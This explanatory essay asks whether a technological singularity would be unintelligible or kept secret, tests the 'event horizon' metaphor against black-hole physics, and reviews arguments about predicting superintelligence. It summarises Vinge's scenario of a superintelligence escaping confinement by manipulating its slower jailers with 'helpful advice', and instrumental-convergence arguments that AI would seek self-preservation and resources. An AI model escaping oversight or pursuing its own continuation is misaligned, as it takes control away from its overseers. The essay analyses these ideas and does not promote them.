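# Whether the technological singularity would be unintelligible or secret, and what its "event horizon" means

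## What is the technological singularity, and who would be outside it?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, and the world changes faster or more deeply than people can follow. In most versions, the greater intelligence is artificial. An AI system becomes good enough at designing AI systems to build a better one, which then builds an even better one in less time, and so on. Writers call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. The expected result is superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

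People often add that nobody outside the transition could see what lies beyond it, much as nobody outside a black hole can see past its event horizon, the boundary beyond which no signal can escape. This might be true for two different reasons. The new world might be too hard for outsiders to understand, or the people and machines that understand it might keep it secret.

People use the word loosely. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers discuss AI safety, defines it as anything from a period of rapid change to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted its users into schools. Some mean that technological change feeds on itself and accelerates, some that minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind, and some that such minds will improve themselves in a loop. He complained that people mix these claims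 together. Although modest versions of the claims support each other, the strong versions contradict each other. For example, anyone who extends a smooth curve of progress to 2099 cannot also hold that the future after smarter-than-human AI is absolutely unpredictable.

### Ulam's report and Good's argument

A review of the debate, *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), traces the modern sense of the term to the mathematician John von Neumann. The evidence is one sentence in an obituary, *John von Neumann* (1958), by his friend Stanisław Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not go on.

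Later writers have read a lot into that sentence, but Ulam was paraphrasing, and he did not record which of the two men used the word "singularity." Just before that sentence, he quotes von Neumann directly on the worry that people might one day stop valuing abstract science, so the context is a conversation about changing human interests. In a letter sent with the draft, Ulam called the text hasty and uncorrected, though he expected to have time for changes. I would therefore not rely on the sentence's exact wording.

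 The phrase is Ulam's, at one remove from the conversation, and little should hang on it.

The word "essential" may still matter, because in mathematics an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves so erratically that, however close one gets, its values come arbitrarily near to every complex number. At a pole, another kind of singularity, the function grows without limit. If Ulam meant the technical sense, he was describing lost predictability rather than runaway growth, but he did not elaborate.

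Von Neumann also did not mention machines smarter than people. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, whose *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) made the term popular, thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Von Neumann's own writing fits that reading. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), an essay for *Fortune*, he argued from experience that even modest technological changes transform political and social relationships.

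The idea of ultraintelligent machines came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

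Quotations often drop the condition Good attached to that conclusion. The version in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends just before it. Vinge includes the full condition, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was therefore relying on a machine that would share what it knew and on people who could use the explanation. He also thought someone would probably build the machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

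The argument implies that each machine would be better than its designer, but it does not settle how much better, or how long each would take to build.

### The loop with numbers in it

Suppose the first generation of AI takes 12 months to build, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The total time, in months, is

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 / (1 − ½) = 24.

The first five generations take 23.25 months in total. The tenth takes about 17 hours and the twentieth about a minute. Any finite number of generations fits before the end of month 24.

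Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) quotes a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, which also explains the halving. In it, researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Once AIs running on those computers do the research, each doubling also doubles the speed of the researchers, so the next two years' worth of work takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The series adds up to four years.

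This result depends on the assumption that the time per generation keeps shrinking by a constant proportion forever. If each generation took 90% as long as the last, the sum would still be finite, at 120 months. If the time stopped shrinking and every generation took 12 months, ten generations would take ten years, and there would be no date by which endless generations were complete. The total can also grow without limit even if the time keeps shrinking. With building times of 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months (12 divided by the generation's number), a thousand generations take only about seven and a half years, but adding more generations eventually pushes the total past any limit. And if some step, such as manufacturing a chip or running an experiment, always takes at least a month, there can never be more than twelve generations a year.

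The second assumption is that improvements do not shrink too quickly from one generation to the next. If each improvement is half the size of the previous one, ability never passes a fixed limit, however many generations there are. Hutter, drawing on the philosopher David Chalmers, lists diminishing returns among the possible obstacles, along with limits on intelligence, disasters, and people deciding not to go ahead. He also expects the laws of physics to rule out a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, an infinite change in finite time.

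Outsiders could have great trouble keeping up with growth even if it never became infinite. Hutter cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Hanson suggested that superhuman intelligence might cut the next doubling time to a month or even a week. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. People living beside it would struggle greatly to keep up, even though an economy with a constant doubling time never reaches infinity.

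### Three kinds of outsider

Some people are outside the transition because they live before it. For them, "we cannot see beyond it" means that they cannot forecast what comes after. Good's readers in 1965 were in this position, and so is everyone today if the transition is still to come. As Yudkowsky describes the strong claim, one would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) quotes a reply that people will create these minds, may influence their values, and could predict a fair amount from those values. Either way, this kind of ignorance can end without anyone explaining or disclosing anything, because people who wait will see some of what happens.

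Other people live during or after the transition and cannot follow it, even with access to every document. For them, the phrase means that they cannot understand what is in front of them. Hutter's outsider, an ordinary biological human watching accelerated minds, is in this position. For a while, he suggests, outsiders could record what the machines do and study it in slow motion, with a growing lag. Later they could measure only coarse statistical properties and might no longer recognize the process as intelligent at all, so waiting makes their predicament worse.

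A small case occurred in October 2026, when OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years and had the whole paper. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), published her first reactions in *Shtetl-Optimized*. She said the paper was impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "some alien craziness". She was reacting one day after the release, so this is good evidence of a delay in understanding but very weak evidence of a permanent limit.

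The remaining outsiders could understand the matter but lack access to it, so for them "we cannot see beyond it" means that someone is withholding information. Disclosure ends this kind of ignorance, at least for experts. Many cryptographers lacked access in late November 2026, while several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) already had results that Anthropic had shared with them on 16 November, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

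One person can be an outsider in all these ways, or an insider on one subject and an outsider on another. A lab employee, for example, may have access to a proof but be unable to follow it. Problems arise when people treat an argument about one of these situations as an argument about another. *A World of Views* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014) describes the singularity as the symbol of an event impossible to grasp "conceptually or even metaphorically", much less to predict. That puts understanding and prediction on one scale, with prediction as the harder task, but either is possible without the other. Nobody in 1900 predicted the internet, yet many people born before it existed learned how it works. Hutter expects a society near the singularity to become incomprehensible to present-day humans, but still thinks some general features may be predictable.

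### Two explanations of the same ignorance

The *unintelligibility view* is the claim that outsiders would fail to understand the post-singularity world even if nobody hid anything from them. The *secrecy view* is the claim that outsiders would be ignorant because those who know about that world would withhold their knowledge as too dangerous or too valuable to share. Both views concern what people could learn once that world exists, so neither follows from the difficulty of forecasting it.

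If everyone who holds a relevant document published it, any ignorance that remained among people who had had time to study the material would support the unintelligibility view, and any that disappeared would support the secrecy view.

Both views can be true of the same world, since they can apply to different discoveries. For example, there might be a published proof that nobody can follow and a secret weapon design that any competent engineer could. The two views can also apply to different aspects of one discovery. An outsider might easily understand that a cipher is broken, if told, but never understand why the attack works. A lab can even keep a proof secret when none of its staff understands it, as long as they know that it is correct and what it would let people do.

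The unintelligibility and secrecy views conflict only over why a particular person lacks a particular piece of knowledge. If someone could not understand a document even with access to it, secrecy is not what keeps them from understanding it. So the useful disagreement is about how much of outsiders' ignorance would remain if everything were disclosed.

Explicit comparisons of the two explanations, unintelligibility and secrecy, are hard to find. The most likely place to find one is Aaronson's blog in the last week of November 2026, where both appear within days, and sometimes paragraphs, of each other. On 25 November, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that people might take years to understand the new AI solutions. In the same post, he was virtually certain that the labs had undisclosed cryptographic "bombshells", and he compared the week to how he had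 always imagined the start of an AI singularity. He did not ask which of the two would do more to keep people uninformed. Two days later, Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, knew of a coming result that he could not describe on the record. He came closest to connecting the two explanations on 30 November, when Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, wrote that he most wanted to understand how a new quantum algorithm worked, and that nobody could know until Anthropic released the paper. People needed access to the algorithm before the question of whether they could understand it arose. The first commenters discussed the mathematics, the press coverage and his handling of the affair.

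Comparing these views therefore mostly means joining two separate literatures. Writers on the singularity ask what lesser minds could predict or understand, and tend to assume that those minds could observe what the greater minds do. Writers on secrecy study human institutions. *Secret Innovation*, for example, is about knowledge that people could understand but were not allowed to have. It examines how agencies such as the CIA and DARPA, the US military's research agency, have kept producing radical inventions while often discouraging even their own staff from sharing information.

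As of early December 2026, AI systems make major mathematical discoveries faster than people can absorb them. OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October alone. In November Anthropic proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. On 23 November both companies proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Those last proofs came with certificates for Lean, a program that mechanically checks every step of a formally written proof. People can still catch up in places. For example, three computer scientists verified an AI's ideas for a faster algorithm on networks and rewrote them more clearly. People disagree about whether any of this is the singularity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July that we are now in it,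 a claim that Mapping Ignorance's *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026) rejected. By 6 December he was instead placing humanity on its "eve" and calling for common limits on how fast AI may improve itself, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*.

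## What does the "event horizon" comparison claim, and does it hold?

Vinge first compared the transition to a black hole in January 1983, in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. In his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* he calls the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The mathematician Klainerman (2026) quotes the comparison in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. Vinge predicted that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", and people will no longer understand the world. His comparison was thus to the black hole's centre rather than its edge.

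Physicists call the centre of a black hole the singularity, so the name fitted the picture. Vinge's claim was about understanding, and he made the same claim in his fiction. The writer Stewart Brand, who explained the metaphor in *The Singularity* (1999), quotes characters in Vinge's mid-1980s stories who describe the event as a place where extrapolation fails and people need new models that are beyond their intelligence. In a 1995 interview in Elon University's collection of predictions, Vinge explained the name the same way, saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

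Vinge's best-known essay on the subject, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, contains neither "event horizon" nor "black hole". He writes that science-fiction writers ran into "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations ended in the unknowable much sooner, and even an interplanetary empire seemed to belong to a posthuman age. His only comparison from physics is with a shock wave in a gas, because the singularity moves closer as we accelerate. A black hole has no equivalent effect, since its size depends on its mass and not on how fast anyone is travelling.

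Vinge also predicted some features of the future he called unknowable. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind different in kind. To show the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought the strong kind was the better guide to what would follow. Among other things, he expected such minds to copy and merge parts of themselves and to communicate far faster than speech allows.

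The magazine version of Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) uses the phrase "event horizon" only in Brand's signed introduction. Brand left open whether we are approaching a metaphorical event horizon "beyond which everything becomes unrecognizable". Someone may have used the phrase this way earlier. In 1999 Brand extended the image to a horizon that separates people alive at the same time. He imagined some riding each new technology over it into invisibility, while others lagged behind, still feeling the technology's pull but no longer able to see it.

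Yudkowsky then used the phrase to name one of three schools of thought about the singularity. He listed Ray Kurzweil as the best-known advocate of Accelerating Change, Good and himself as advocates of the Intelligence Explosion, and only Vinge as an advocate of the Event Horizon. He also called the Event Horizon thesis the original meaning of "singularity". The school's core claim is that the future will be different in kind, and its strong claim is that the future is absolutely unpredictable. Neither claim involves a boundary that stops signals or a point of no return, so by 2007 "event horizon" could simply mean unpredictability.

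### A point of no return

Elon Musk and Sam Altman use the phrase differently, apparently to mean a point of no return. On 23 February 2025 Musk posted "We are on the event horizon of the singularity", as the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk's big warning on the AI 'singularity'* reported. In January 2026 he said in a podcast that the singularity is "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon" (LaPresse, 2026). Altman (2025) began *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Fortune (2025) took this to mean that AI had begun to improve itself, but the essay is more cautious. Altman writes that AI helps people do AI research faster, which he calls a "larval version" of self-improvement and distinguishes from a system that rewrites its own code without help. Klainerman reads both men as describing a point of no return,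 and doubts that AI has crossed one.

Someone falling into a black hole crosses the event horizon first and then reaches the singularity. Musk's statements follow that order, since he said in the January podcast that we had entered the singularity, but Altman's do not. Altman said in June 2025 that we had passed the event horizon. In July 2026 he said "We're now, like, in the singularity," according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), and in December he said we were on the eve of the singularity.

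Altman's remarks in the December podcast interview also conflict with the idea of no return, even if the comparison isn't held to strict physics. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he asked for limits on AI so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". He was not very confident that people could "push the button" on full self-improvement without something going wrong. In both remarks, he assumes that people can still decide not to start it.

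Vinge's argument for no return does not depend on AI crossing a threshold. He wrote that even if every government feared the singularity, the economic and military advantages of each advance are so great that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. On this argument, competition between people creates the point of no return, which arrives as soon as the technology is possible. An agreement that bound all the competitors would remove it, which makes it unlike a black hole's event horizon, where physics rules out escape.

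### What a horizon is in physics

The event horizon is the edge of a black hole and is distinct from the singularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) defines the singularity as "a breakdown in spacetime", in its geometry or some other basic structure. General relativity predicts no such breakdown at the horizon.

For a black hole that does not rotate, the horizon is a sphere of radius

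R = 2GM/c²

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass and c the speed of light. Newton's physics gives the same formula. The speed needed to escape from distance r is √(2GM/r), and setting that equal to c and solving for r gives R. The meaning is different, though. In Newton's picture, light could rise some way from inside that radius and fall back, like a ball. In general relativity, light inside the horizon never moves outward at all.

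An event horizon for the Sun's mass, about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, would have a radius of about 3 kilometres. The Sun has no horizon because its radius is about 700,000 kilometres. For the Earth's mass, the horizon's radius would be about 9 millimetres.

A distant observer never sees anything cross the horizon. A falling probe appears to slow down, redden and fade, partly because clocks run slower near the hole. A clock held still at distance r ticks at √(1 − R/r) times the rate of a distant one, where R is the horizon's radius. It ticks at half the distant rate at four-thirds of that radius, and at about a tenth at 1.01 times the radius.

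The person falling in, by contrast, crosses in a finite time by their own watch and "would find no abnormalities", according to Encyclopedia Britannica's *Event Horizon*. The black hole must be about 10,000 solar masses or more, or differences in gravity will kill them before they reach the horizon. Light counts as trapped only if it never gets out, so the horizon's location depends on the whole future of spacetime, and no instrument on board can detect the crossing. Light from outside still reaches them, but they cannot avoid the singularity. In a black hole with the mass of the Sun, anything that crosses the horizon reaches the singularity within about 15 millionths of a second, however it uses its engines.

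The comparison fits one part of Altman's essay. He found life past the event horizon "much less weird than it seems like it should be", and someone who had crossed a black hole's event horizon would notice nothing odd too. But someone nowhere near a black hole would also notice nothing odd, so the lack of weirdness is not evidence either way.

### Does the boundary stay where it is?

A black hole's mass determines where its horizon is, and an observer can get closer to it. A prediction horizon, which is how far ahead an observer can usefully forecast, moves forward with the observer. Altman's essay also describes this second kind. He writes that exponential progress always looks "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". His example is that in 2020, the idea of being close to human-level AI by 2025 would have sounded wild, but living through those years felt much more ordinary.

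A short blog post, *The event horizon is near*, argues that a black hole behaves like this too, because the horizon always appears further down to someone falling in. A dark region does appear ahead of the falling observer, even after the crossing, but the actual boundary does not retreat, and the observer crosses it once.

A prediction horizon can shrink while it moves. Suppose a forecaster can see three doublings of the economy ahead. That gives 45 years of warning if the economy doubles every 15 years, but only three months if it doubles every month. Vinge's science-fiction writers were complaining about something close to this. Altman also seems to have a short horizon, since he told his interviewers in December 2026 that he could not make a confident prediction about 2029.

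The horizon does come to a halt in one idealised case, the loop whose building times start at 12 months and keep halving. A forecaster who can see three generations ahead can see to month 21 at the start, to month 22.5 when the first generation is ready, and to month 23.25 when the second is. The forecast never gets past month 24, so a fixed wall across the future is a good description of this case.

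But the boundary is fixed only if building times keep halving forever. If every generation takes at least a month, three generations ahead is always at least three months ahead, so the horizon keeps moving.

### Can anything get out?

No message can leave a black hole, but people and machines inside a technological transition can publish. OpenAI's proofs of autumn 2026, for example, appeared as papers that anyone could download, even if few people could understand them.

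Vinge's argument against confining a superintelligence assumes that it can send messages out. He asks the reader to imagine being a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for them. Over some years, Vinge argues, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free. The jailers would hear the advice and act on it without seeing where it leads.

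The comparison also reverses the speeds. As a probe approaches a black hole, an observer sees it slow down and receives less and less light from it. In an intelligence explosion, observers would see the machines speed up and might receive more and more material from them. Moshkovitz's situation was unlike that of an astronomer waiting for a signal, because she had a whole paper but could not read it unaided.

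### Is it in the same place for everyone?

Distant observers all agree on where a black hole's horizon is, and none of them can see past it, whatever their expertise. By contrast, how much people can follow of a technological transition depends on their training, tools and access. The AI systems that produce a result may also help people read it, as they did for Moshkovitz.

Some horizons in physics depend on the observer. A rocket that accelerated forever would outrun the light from some events behind it, so its crew would never see them. If the crew turned the engine off, the light would catch up and the horizon would disappear. This is closer to how people differ in what they can know, because the observer can do something about the horizon, but people compare the technological singularity to a black hole instead.

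A black hole's horizon is also sharp, so a thing is either inside it or outside. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that intelligence has many dimensions and that AI has progressed much more on some than on others, so he doubts there will be a single "magic moment". If he is right, there may be many boundaries, one for each subject, which people and machines reach at different times.

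### No forecast, no return, no news

The event horizon comparison merges three claims: nobody can forecast what comes after the transition, nobody can turn back from it, and no news comes out from inside. Eden (2016) makes all three in one paragraph of *The Singularity Controversy*. Eden writes that we cannot "understand or foresee" what follows a singularity, just as we cannot peek into a black hole, whose horizon hides events from outside observers and is also "a point of no return". The physics in that paragraph is about news and return, so it does not support the conclusion that we cannot forecast or understand what follows.

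Physicists outside a black hole can use general relativity to predict what will happen to a probe after it crosses the event horizon, until it gets close to the singularity. They can never check the prediction, because no signal comes back. Prediction breaks down at the singularity, as Stephen Hawking says in the passage that Brand quotes to explain the metaphor. Vinge's original comparison with the centre of the black hole therefore fits a claim about unpredictability better than the comparison with the event horizon.

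Whether people can turn back is a separate matter from what they know or understand. Altman could be right that the takeoff has started and cannot be stopped, and everything that followed might still be easy to understand. People might also stop AI development tomorrow and still be unable to follow the proofs they already have.

The secrecy view fits only the claim about news. If a lab or government withholds a discovery, outsiders do not hear about it, but they might have understood it or seen it coming, and might still be able to stop whatever produced it. Even here the fit is loose, because people keep secrets by choice and can reveal as much as they like. Sanders reports that on 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI told the public that they had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, while the findings themselves went to the US government. Outsiders can also learn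 a little about a black hole, such as its mass from the orbits of nearby stars, but nobody inside it decides how much they learn.

The unintelligibility view, that people would receive information about the technological singularity but could not make sense of it, does not fit any of the three claims well. A closer comparison from physics is the "naked" singularity, which some solutions of general relativity contain. It has no horizon, so light from it could reach observers outside, but they could not use the theory to predict what would come from it.

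The secrecy view is closer to an event horizon with nothing strange behind it. If all the stars of the Milky Way drifted together, they would fall inside a shared event horizon long before they collided. People on planets inside it could live ordinary lives until the final collapse, and outsiders would understand those lives if they could hear about them.

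## Can people predict what a more intelligent mind will do?

People can often predict what a more intelligent mind will achieve, but not how. The best-known argument that superintelligence is unpredictable concerns only the methods it would use.

### The argument from contradiction

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives the argument as a proof in *Unpredictability of AI*. Set out in steps, it runs:

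1. A superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than any person.
2. Suppose that some person could accurately predict every decision a superintelligence makes.
3. That person could make the same decisions, by doing whatever they predicted the superintelligence would do.
4. Someone who can make the same decisions as a superintelligence is as intelligent as it is.
5. This contradicts step 1, so no person can predict every decision.

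The proof shows that no one can predict every decision a superintelligence makes, but it allows for someone who predicts nine in ten. Yampolskiy accepts that people could do better than chance. The proof also leaves open whether people can predict the results of those decisions. An entry on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, points out that anyone who knows a superintelligence's goals can predict that it will probably achieve them, whatever method it uses.

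Step 4 is the weakest because it equates intelligence with the decisions someone can produce. A person who had the superintelligence's program and a fast enough computer could run a copy and read off each decision in advance, without becoming any more intelligent. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* avoids this problem by stating only that people who write a superhuman chess program give up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid". This repairs the argument but limits it to unaided people. That limit matters less in practice, because the copy would itself be a superintelligence and would need to receive everything the original receives.

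Step 4 also applies only where the range of possible decisions is wide. An ordinary adult can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and no superintelligence could do better against them. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* makes an exception for tasks like this, which are very simple and closed off from the rest of the world. People may already know the best move in such tasks, in which case a greater mind can't surprise them with a better one.

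The argument applies to machines as well as people. In an intelligence explosion, no generation could predict exactly what its successor would do, so each would have to approve its successor's design without that knowledge. Even superintelligent designers would therefore need some way to predict results without predicting actions.

### Losing at chess to unpredictable moves

One of Yampolskiy's examples is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did not know which move it would make each turn, but they knew it would try to win.

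Chess ratings put numbers on this. The Elo system rates players from their past results, and it gives the stronger player's expected score in a game as

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference between the two ratings. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With equal ratings, E is 0.5. It rises to 0.76 at a gap of 200 points and 0.91 at 400. At 800 points, 10^(−2) is 0.01, so E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The weaker player can expect to take roughly one point from a hundred games.

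That player still cannot predict the opponent's exact moves. Suppose the opponent makes 40 moves and the player has a 50% chance of guessing each one. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting all 40 right is one in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Even with a 90% chance of guessing each move, it would be only 1.5%.

As the gap in skill widens, the weaker player generally becomes less sure of the stronger player's moves and more sure of the result. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after Vinge. It sounds paradoxical because the moves determine the result. LessWrong explains it with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. In each position, an observer assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities.

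The observer has exactly the same expectations of both programs for any single move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly. A surprising move by Deep Blue probably means that the program has found something the observer missed, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

The observer thus predicts the result from knowing that Deep Blue is trying to win and is good at it, not from combining predictions of individual moves. With unlimited computing power, the observer could work out Deep Blue's moves exactly and would not need to reason from its goal and skill.

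In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes visiting an unfamiliar city, where a friend drives him to the airport. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, provided that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the city. A reader replied that there is nothing mysterious about this, since people can also predict roughly how warm a room with a thermostat set to 20°C will be without knowing when the heating will come on. The reader is right, and the comparison supports the case for predictability. People can forecast a result without following a system's thinking, but they need evidence that the system reliably steers towards a known target and has enough power to reach it.

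### What chess leaves out

Chess has a known goal, fixed rules and a clear result. A superintelligence acting in the world might offer none of these.

The rules of chess limit what the stronger side can do. Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do, but can be confident that it will act only on the board. But a superintelligence might use facts that people have not discovered, so that they would not recognize its plan as good even if they saw it. The usual precedent is that people in the tenth century could not have listed the options open to people in the twentieth, though both had the same kind of brain.

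How much a more intelligent mind could surprise people depends on how well they understand the subject. They know enough chemistry to be confident that no mind will turn lead into gold with chemical reactions. They know much less about human psychology, and discoveries about how to influence people have often been surprising. They should therefore be much less confident in predicting that a superintelligence could not persuade its operators of something.

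It also matters how clearly the goal defines the result. Checkmate is well defined, but "make the world better", Yampolskiy's example of a vague goal, could describe very different worlds. Two forecasters might both be sure that a superintelligence would achieve this goal and still disagree about almost everything that would happen.

It matters little how a chess player wins, but it does matter how a driver gets to the airport. A passenger who is sure of arriving may not know whether the driver will run red lights. Yampolskiy writes that most paths to a desirable state of the world are themselves undesirable and unsafe. He does not say how to count paths, and a system that cared about side effects would not pick one at random. But he is right that a correct prediction of the outcome can leave out the harm done in reaching it.

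The Elo formula also needs a record of games, which nobody would have for a new superintelligence. And it helps predict the winner only when the players are unequal. If two equally capable superintelligences wanted incompatible things, E would be 0.5, and an outsider who knew both goals perfectly could not predict which would get its way.

### The 1998 symposium

The fullest early debate on this question took place in 1998. Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, describes inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week open discussion followed on a mailing list that September. In his replies, Vinge remarked that these commenters mostly doubted his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, whereas people he had talked to before mostly doubted that machines could match human minds.

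The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the earlier argument that people could predict a fair amount from the values they give a superintelligence. *Unpredictability of AI* quotes his comment, "Singularity and Predictability", at length. Bostrom expected a superintelligence's technology to let it reshape the world to suit those values. He thought the most influential people at the time of its creation would probably hold one of a fairly small number of plausible values. Each value corresponds to a state of the world that contains as much as possible of whatever it favours. Bostrom called these states attractors and expected the world to settle into one of them. A forecaster could therefore learn a lot by studying the creators, without following any of the superintelligence's reasoning.

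Bostrom saw two gaps in this argument. The creators might give the superintelligence the wrong values by accident, and even with the right ones it could be hard to work out what arrangement of matter would best satisfy them. The first is more serious, because if training produces values that nobody intended, studying the creators does little to predict what the superintelligence will do. The argument also predicts where the world ends up, perhaps after a very long time, while people living through the transition would mostly want to know about the next few years.

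Bostrom's most confident prediction was that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, whatever its creators' values. He also thought that if several independent superintelligences competed, people could use economics to predict some of their behaviour.

The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested identifying what even a more intelligent mind could not do. Physics forbids sending signals faster than light, for example, and people can learn about such limits without knowing what technologies will exist. Nielsen hoped that computer science would supply more limits, and an AI system's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture has now done so. It implies that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can be guaranteed to beat certain known approximations on many optimization problems, however intelligent its inventor.

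Hanson himself objected to Vinge's suggestion that people would understand superhuman minds about as well as goldfish understand people. He replied that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly at all. People can, so they should be able to grasp the general nature of many minds more capable than their own, and groups of people already manage systems that no member fully understands. He thought the future was uncertain in the usual way, with no point beyond which prediction became impossible. He also complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped intelligent people from thinking about the subject.

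A participant in the open discussion argued that even insects can make useful predictions about people. A butterfly does not know what a person is, but it treats large moving animals as threats and flies away, and this prediction of danger is often good. It succeeds because it predicts only what it needs to. People might likewise predict the few things about a superintelligence that affect them most. However, an insect's instincts come from a long evolutionary history with large animals, and people have no such history with superintelligence.

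Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He restated his claim more mildly, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past ones. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he had come to find a more moderate view plausible. In this view, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's but have extraordinarily good intuition, because much more was happening unconsciously.

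Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, but said Vinge "for some reason" still liked the word. Even so, Vinge wrote that if the transition came slowly, it would be "a matter of life and death" to keep speculating about superhuman minds.

### Goals that most minds would share

Bostrom's method requires a forecaster to know what the superintelligence values. Another argument, usually called instrumental convergence, is meant to work without that knowledge. An agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it continues to exist, keeps the same goal, and has plenty of knowledge and resources. A forecaster can therefore expect a superintelligence to seek these things whether it ultimately wants to cure diseases or make paperclips.

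LessWrong illustrates the idea with a giant alien machine. Explorers who found superconducting cables in it could guess that the cables were there to carry electricity efficiently. They could recognize the machine as the work of an intelligent designer without knowing what the electricity was for.

Yampolskiy calls such goals universal and writes that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on them. That is too strong, because an agent whose only goal is to switch itself off has no use for survival. A weaker claim about most goals is consistent with this example, but it depends on the goals being large and long-lasting, since a system whose only goal is to finish one small task by Friday gains little from acquiring more resources.

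Nielsen raised a related doubt at the symposium. He observed that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and argued that very intelligent machines might not want to dominate the parts of life that people care about. Vinge agreed that people and superhuman minds might coexist, and imagined that the superhuman minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data can move faster. But he worried that second- and third-rate superhumans might stay behind.

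Even where the argument works, it predicts a general tendency rather than a specific decision. Chess players of every style try to keep their pieces, because pieces are resources, but a strong player will sometimes give up a queen to win. A weaker opponent who relied on the general rule would fail to predict that decisive move. The argument is more useful for deciding what to guard against than for forecasting what a particular system will do.

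### Theorems about programs

Yampolskiy also appeals to results in mathematics and computer science. The simplest goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a program P could correctly determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Someone could then write a program D that runs P on D's own code and does the opposite of the result, running forever if the result is that D will stop and stopping if the result is that D will run forever. P's result for D would be wrong, so no such P can exist.

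Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute (one that some programs have and others lack). An essay in Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011) applies the same argument to people, who could deliberately defy a prediction of their own actions. The essay also argues by counting that most processes are unpredictable, because predicting a process means knowing a shortcut to its outcome, and there are too few shortcuts for most processes to have one.

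These results concern methods that must work for every program, so they do not prevent anyone from predicting a particular one. A program that prints the number 7 and stops is predictable, and Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, grants that people can fully verify a simple tic-tac-toe program. Engineers can also refuse to use any program whose behaviour they cannot prove, although nobody has such proofs for today's large AI models.

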